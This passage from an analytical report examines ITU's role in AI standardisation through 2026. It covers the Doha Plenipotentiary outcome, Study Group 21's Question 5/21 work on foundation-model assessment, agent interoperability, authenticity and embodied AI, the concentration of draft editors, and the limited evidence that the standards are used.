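ITU's secretariat makes the case for a larger role in its March 2026 report. It points out that ITU leads AI for Good with more than 50 UN partners and co-chairs, with UNESCO, a working group on AI that covers over 60 UN bodies. ITU also belongs to the joint secretariat of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the UN's scientific panel on AI. Workshops for developing countries, held in India, Malaysia, Bhutan and Cambodia, trained 253 people from 16 Member States in 2025. The secretariat ends the report by reminding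 readers that it has asked for more money for this work, so the report is not a neutral assessment.

Egypt made the developing countries' case at ITU's 2025 development conference in Baku, which adopted Resolution 91 on AI. According to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*, Egypt's proposal tasked ITU's development arm with providing technical assistance and training. Egypt answered objections from regional groups and individual countries to secure consensus. It also negotiated AI into the agenda of the development arm's study group on digital transformation, which Egypt is to chair from 2026 to 2029.

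Most of this is compatible with a narrow scope for standards. Training officials or convening UN agencies does not require ITU-T to write general AI standards, and Resolution 101 already provides for technical guidance to developing countries. Kim warns against a broad role in governance but also thinks it would be wrong to neglect the gap in access to AI. The needs of developing countries are a better argument for funding and training than for a wider technical mandate.

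The secretariat answers the charge of duplication by pointing to its cooperation with other standards bodies. ITU runs a database with ISO, IEC and IEEE that lists over 800 AI standards and technical publications. The database helps engineers find overlapping standards, but it does not stop two bodies from writing them. ITU itself counts more than 470 AI standards and related publications, including those still in development. As Kim argues, the number matters less than whether products work together and whether anyone uses the standards.

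### The 2026 Plenipotentiary Conference

Governments had another chance to settle the scope in November 2026 at the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha, ITU's highest authority, which can set priorities for all three ITU sectors. The conference already had a resolution on AI, ITU's *Resolution 214* (2022), whose title also links AI to telecommunications and ICTs. It is the first document recalled in Resolution 101.

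China, India, Vietnam and Australia were among those that proposed amendments to Resolution 214, according to Kim. The US representative opposed a larger role for ITU in regulating or controlling AI. Not all the amendments were meant to expand ITU's role. Australia wanted tighter control over existing work, with more transparency and financial sustainability for AI for Good and closer supervision by the Council.

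The conference ended on 27 November with a consensus on AI, according to ITU's *Press Releases, Media Advisories and Statements*. Gibson (2026) summarises the agreed priorities in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*. ITU is to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support international AI standards and best practices for more efficient and resilient ICTs, and help developing countries build the skills to benefit from AI. A separate priority covers AI-enabled cities and communities, which Study Group 20 handles within ITU-T.

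These priorities resemble Resolution 101. The standards are again for ICTs, and the summary mentions security but not safety or trustworthiness. Supporters of a narrow scope seem to have kept it, but the dispute was over single words, so a summary is weak evidence. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 158 of the 179 governments present signed the Final Acts, and that only authorised ITU users can open the provisional text. In the public summary, the phrase about "secure and interoperable use" applies to AI technologies in general. If the resolution has the same wording, members who want a wider role for ITU can cite it.

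## The AI work programme since January 2025

Study Group 21's members decide which AI standards to write, within the terms of the group's Questions. Neither Resolution 101 nor the Doha conference settled that choice. Most of the AI work takes place under Question 5/21, though ITU notes that the Questions on accessibility, health, culture and visual systems also deal with AI.

### What Question 5/21 covers

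ITU's *AI-enabled multimedia applications* sets out the terms of the Question. The study items include the old Question's work on scope, use cases, data, assessment and accessibility. They also cover:

- techniques that automate multimedia tasks;
- applications that use AI-generated content, including those built on foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks);
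- the characteristics AI systems need for multimedia;
- how AI may affect existing applications.

The item on AI-generated content lets experts study the techniques behind such content but excludes "works related to content itself, such as creation, inspection, regulation, etc." A standard could therefore specify how well a video generator should perform, but not what it may show or how a website should check the videos. ITU does not explain why, but the exclusion keeps the Question away from rules on speech, on which governments are unlikely to agree.

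Two tasks go beyond those of the old Question: specifying the architecture of AI platforms and identifying uses in industries such as manufacturing and energy. The second task helps explain why some of the standards are only loosely connected to multimedia. In July 2026 the study group approved F.748.75, on robots that inspect transport tunnels by sight and sound, and F.748.76, on analysing the sounds of electrical equipment.

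### Output by meeting

Attendance was similar at the study group's first and third full meetings, though the number of countries fell from 39, by the count in ITU (2025), to 35. Working parties met in between to deal with drafts that were ready. ITU (2026) covers the meeting of Working Party 3, which oversees Question 5/21, and ITU (2025) and ITU (2026) summarise the meetings of the other working parties.

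| Meeting | Participants | Texts given consent | Of these, from Q5/21 | New work items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study Group 21, January 2025 | 499 | 43 | 16 | 67 |
| Working Parties 2 and 4, July 2025 | 68 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Working Parties 1, 2 and 4, March 2026 | 150 | 12 | 0 | 14 |
| Working Party 3, May 2026 | 55 | 8 | 4 | 13 |
| Study Group 21, July 2026 | 509 | 46 | 11 | 63 |

Question 5/21, one of 22 Questions, accounted for 31 of the 114 texts (27 per cent) given consent in these five meetings.

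The table leaves out the second full meeting, held from 6 to 17 October 2025, because ITU restricts its *Report of the second meeting of Study Group 21* (2025) to members with accounts. Fifteen standard numbers between F.748.59 and F.748.79 do not appear in the lists from the other five meetings, so the October meeting probably used most of them. It must also have determined F.748.75 and F.748.76, since no other meeting did so before their approval in July 2026.

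In July 2026 the group dropped eight work items, five of them from Question 5/21. The dropped items included drafts on AI-generated text, software that reads printed characters, and systems for training large language models in parallel.

### F.748.56 on AI-generated content

In January 2025 the group determined only two texts, which put them on the traditional approval route. Both came from Question 5/21 and concern generative AI. F.748.56 is a general framework with requirements for AI-generated content. F.748.57 sets technical requirements and assessment methods for multimedia applications that use generative AI. At the same meeting, the group used the faster route for drafts on AI agents and AI-written code, so it did not treat a text as sensitive just because it concerned AI.

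The next full meeting, in October 2025, was the first that could have approved F.748.56. F.748.56 is not among the four texts that the group approved in July 2026 or the eight work items it dropped. Either the group approved it in October 2025, as the normal timetable would have it, or approval is still pending.

Approval can be slow. F.748.39, on an AI cloud platform for maintaining power grids, entered the traditional route in April 2024 and was approved 27 months later, in July 2026.

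Electricity is the other subject whose texts often take this route. Working Party 3 determined a text on AI analysis of power distribution networks in May 2026, and the study group determined one on visual inspection of smart grids in July. But a text on visual inspection of electrical substations received consent instead at the July meeting. The texts determined in July could gain approval at the next full meeting, in April 2027.

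### Assessing models and connecting agents

F.748.85, which received consent in July 2026, gives criteria for assessing foundation models that work with images and video. It belongs to a series that includes F.748.44, on benchmarks for foundation models, and F.748.74, a framework for evaluating models that combine several kinds of data, such as text and pictures. The group gave consent to F.748.44 in January 2025 and to F.748.74 in May 2026.

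A shared set of criteria could help a buyer compare two suppliers' models, but it is hard to keep current. Models change much faster than ITU-T revises standards, so criteria that separate good models from bad ones in one year may not do so in the next. The periodic reviews requested in Resolution 101 therefore matter more for these criteria than for a video format.

F.748.93, which received consent at the same meeting, sets out a framework and requirements for interoperability between AI agents, so that agents from different suppliers can work together. For example, one company's travel agent may have to book through another's payment agent. A requirements text normally describes what such systems should be able to do and leaves the exact messages they exchange to a later protocol or interface standard. The experts are following that order for software libraries that let AI systems communicate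 across different hardware. In July they finished the requirements and began a separate draft for the programming interface.

Agents have become a large part of the new work. In May 2026 the Question took on a benchmark for agents, a report on classifying them by capability and a report on intelligent assistants. In July it added a report on the infrastructure that agents need. Question 7/21, on visual systems, started two drafts on agents in video surveillance.

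Some of this work is close to that of other study groups, particularly Study Group 13, which studies how agents communicate. ITU's *Agenda, document allocation and work plan (Geneva, 26-30 January 2026)* (2026) shows that a joint coordination activity on AI has existed since 2023. But in May Working Party 3 notified only Study Group 20 of its agent benchmark, and only for information.

Under Question 20/21, cable experts are drafting J.AIID-IBC, a common structure and set of categories for databases of AI incidents. Of all these drafts, it is the closest to AI safety in the everyday sense. If network operators used it, they could compare failures, but it covers only cable networks and would not oblige anyone to report an incident.

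### AI in image and video coding

AI is also part of the work on image and video coding under Question 6/21. In January 2025 the Question's experts and their partners in ISO and IEC finished the core of JPEG AI, a format for still images. A standard for testing whether products conform to JPEG AI received consent in May 2026.

The experts are also preparing a successor to H.266, the newest of the joint video formats. In July 2026 they agreed to call for proposals for technology that compresses video much better than H.266, and they plan to evaluate the proposals in January 2027. Whether the new format will rely on AI depends on what companies submit.

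This work attracts far more people than Working Party 3's own meetings. ITU reported about 400 participants and 200 technical contributions at the joint video team's meetings in early 2025. The working party's meeting in May 2026 had 55 participants.

### Multimedia authenticity

In January 2025 Study Group 21 seemed ready to treat authenticity as a separate subject. It added "authenticity" to the title of Working Party 3 and revised Question 6/21 to clarify how far it covers the authenticity of coded multimedia (compressed images, video and sound). It also set up an ad hoc group under Thomas Wiegand, who had led the focus group on AI for health, with vice-chairs from Huawei and Dolby.

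The ad hoc group was to settle the scope, study items and tasks of a new Question on authenticity by October 2025. It held its second meeting on 2 July 2025, according to ITU's *Draft report of the second meeting of AHG-MMA (2 July 2025)* (2025). By July 2026 it was no longer listed among the study group's ad hoc groups, and the list of Questions included none on authenticity.

ITU gives no reason for not creating a separate Question on authenticity. One likely explanation is that the revised Question 6/21 already covered the subject. The study group was also reducing the number of its Questions, and it had not created one for the metaverse either. But a separate Question would have had its own rapporteur and meetings. Without one, work on authenticity has to compete for time with work on video formats.

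Work on multimedia authenticity continued under two Questions. In July 2026 the study group agreed HSTP-MMAuth, a technical paper from Question 6/21 on the framework, workflows and procedures for authenticating multimedia. At the same meeting, experts in Question 9/21 updated the draft standard, H.MMAuth, and left further work on it to later meetings. Question 9/21 belongs to Working Party 4, so the main draft on authenticity is outside the working party whose title includes "authenticity".

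Much of the coordination takes place outside the study group, in the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration. ITU's *AI and Multimedia authenticity standards collaboration* lists the group's aims as providing a forum for dialogue, mapping existing standards, finding gaps and supporting government policy. According to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, one of the group's three branches is a policy forum.

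The Collaboration does not approve standards. In its technical paper, World Standards Cooperation (2025), the partnership of IEC, ISO and ITU, maps H.MMAuth alongside other bodies' work, such as a standard for photo metadata. The paper also includes two related ITU texts. H.VADS gives criteria for evaluating services that check whether a video is authentic, and H.274 defines additional messages that a video stream can carry. World Standards Cooperation states that the paper is for information and did not go through formal approval.

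The Collaboration can point out a missing standard, but a body such as Study Group 21 has to write it. ITU's secretariat, rather than the study group, reported on the Collaboration to TSAG in January 2026, and TSAG only had to note the report. Study Group 21 told TSAG it was interested in joining a new correspondence group on trust, which could bring the authenticity experts into the wider debate over the term.

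### A report on misinformation

In July 2026 the group agreed a technical report from Question 5/21 on methods for using AI to mitigate misinformation and disinformation. The report is hard to reconcile with the Question's exclusion of the inspection and regulation of AI-generated content, because a system usually has to inspect a message before it can flag it as false.

The exclusion can be read narrowly enough to allow the report. It is part of the study item on AI-generated content, and people also write false stories without AI. The Question's terms allow study items beyond those listed, and the report is about techniques, which the Question may study. A report also imposes no requirements.

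This reading is defensible for a survey of methods, but it would be much weaker for a standard specifying which AI-generated posts platforms should label or remove. If members want such a standard, they should change the terms first, since otherwise the exclusion would mean very little.

### The focus group on embodied AI

Embodied AI is AI in physical systems, such as robots, that sense their surroundings and act on them. ITU held a workshop on the subject on 10 October 2025, during the study group's second meeting (ITU, 2025). The study group then set up an ad hoc group, with a term of nine months, to consider what the study group should do next (ITU, *SG21 ad hoc group on Embodied AI future directions (AHG-EAI)*, 2025). A focus group planned its first online meeting for 6 and 7 May 2026, and the study group closed the ad hoc group in July.

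The focus group's second meeting, in Geneva on 11 July, drew 139 participants from 20 countries and began work on 22 documents. Their subjects include robots in homes, factories, logistics and power grids, systems with several robots, and the division of computing between a robot and the cloud. One document covers the removal of foreign objects from high-voltage switchgear, and another covers "human-centred validation", the closest topic to safety on the list.

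The focus group scheduled 22 online working meetings before its third full meeting, scheduled for 13 to 16 October 2026 in Hangzhou and hosted by the local district government. Study Group 21 will have to decide which of the focus group's documents to turn into standards. Meanwhile, two Question 5/21 drafts on knowledge bases for household robots received consent in July 2026, and the study group agreed the Question's technical report on "world models", which AI systems use to predict how their surroundings will change.

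### Who writes the drafts

Yuntao Wang of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) remains the rapporteur of Question 5/21. The associate rapporteurs are Qing Liu of China Telecom and Yuwei Wang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

The editors, who prepare each draft, are even more concentrated. Question 5/21 took on seven new work items in May 2026 and ten in July. Fifteen of the seventeen have only Chinese editors, and CAICT staff help edit fourteen. Brazilians from the telecommunications regulator and the University of Brasília edit the other two, on trustworthy multimedia in digital public infrastructure and on fighting forest fires.

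This is not true of the whole study group. The new drafts in Question 6/21 have editors from companies and institutes such as Dolby, Apple, Intel and Fraunhofer, and the digital health experts include people from Japan, South Korea and WHO. Western companies do send people to Study Group 21 when they care about the result, but for the most part they have not done so for its general AI standards.

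Texts written largely by institutions from one country may reflect that country's market and priorities. Any member can propose a draft, as Brazil did, or comment on one before approval, but this works as a check only if someone reads the drafts. The working party meeting in May 2026 had 55 participants, 14 of them in person, from only nine countries.

The editors' nationality makes it harder to present a standard as a worldwide consensus, especially if members elsewhere stayed silent because they did not expect to use it. Their nationality does not show that the standard is bad.

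### Evidence of use

Meeting statistics measure how much the group writes, and neither consent nor approval shows that anyone has adopted a standard. ITU's meeting summaries mention no tenders, product tests or national rules that use a Recommendation from Question 5/21.

The organisations that write the texts will probably make some use of them. The State Grid Corporation of China, for example, has editors on three of the seventeen new work items in Question 5/21 and on several inspection drafts in Question 7/21. If it bought equipment to these specifications, the standards would have a large user.

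TSAG asked the study groups for "standards success stories", and Study Group 21 was among those that had replied by January 2026. Such stories could show that particular standards are in use, but study groups will choose their best cases. A count of the AI Recommendations that buyers or regulators cite would be more informative.

In July 2026, Question 5/21 launched a free, open-source tool that uses AI to check draft Recommendations against ITU-T's editorial rules and suggest corrections. The tool should save editors time, though the Question was already producing many texts without it.
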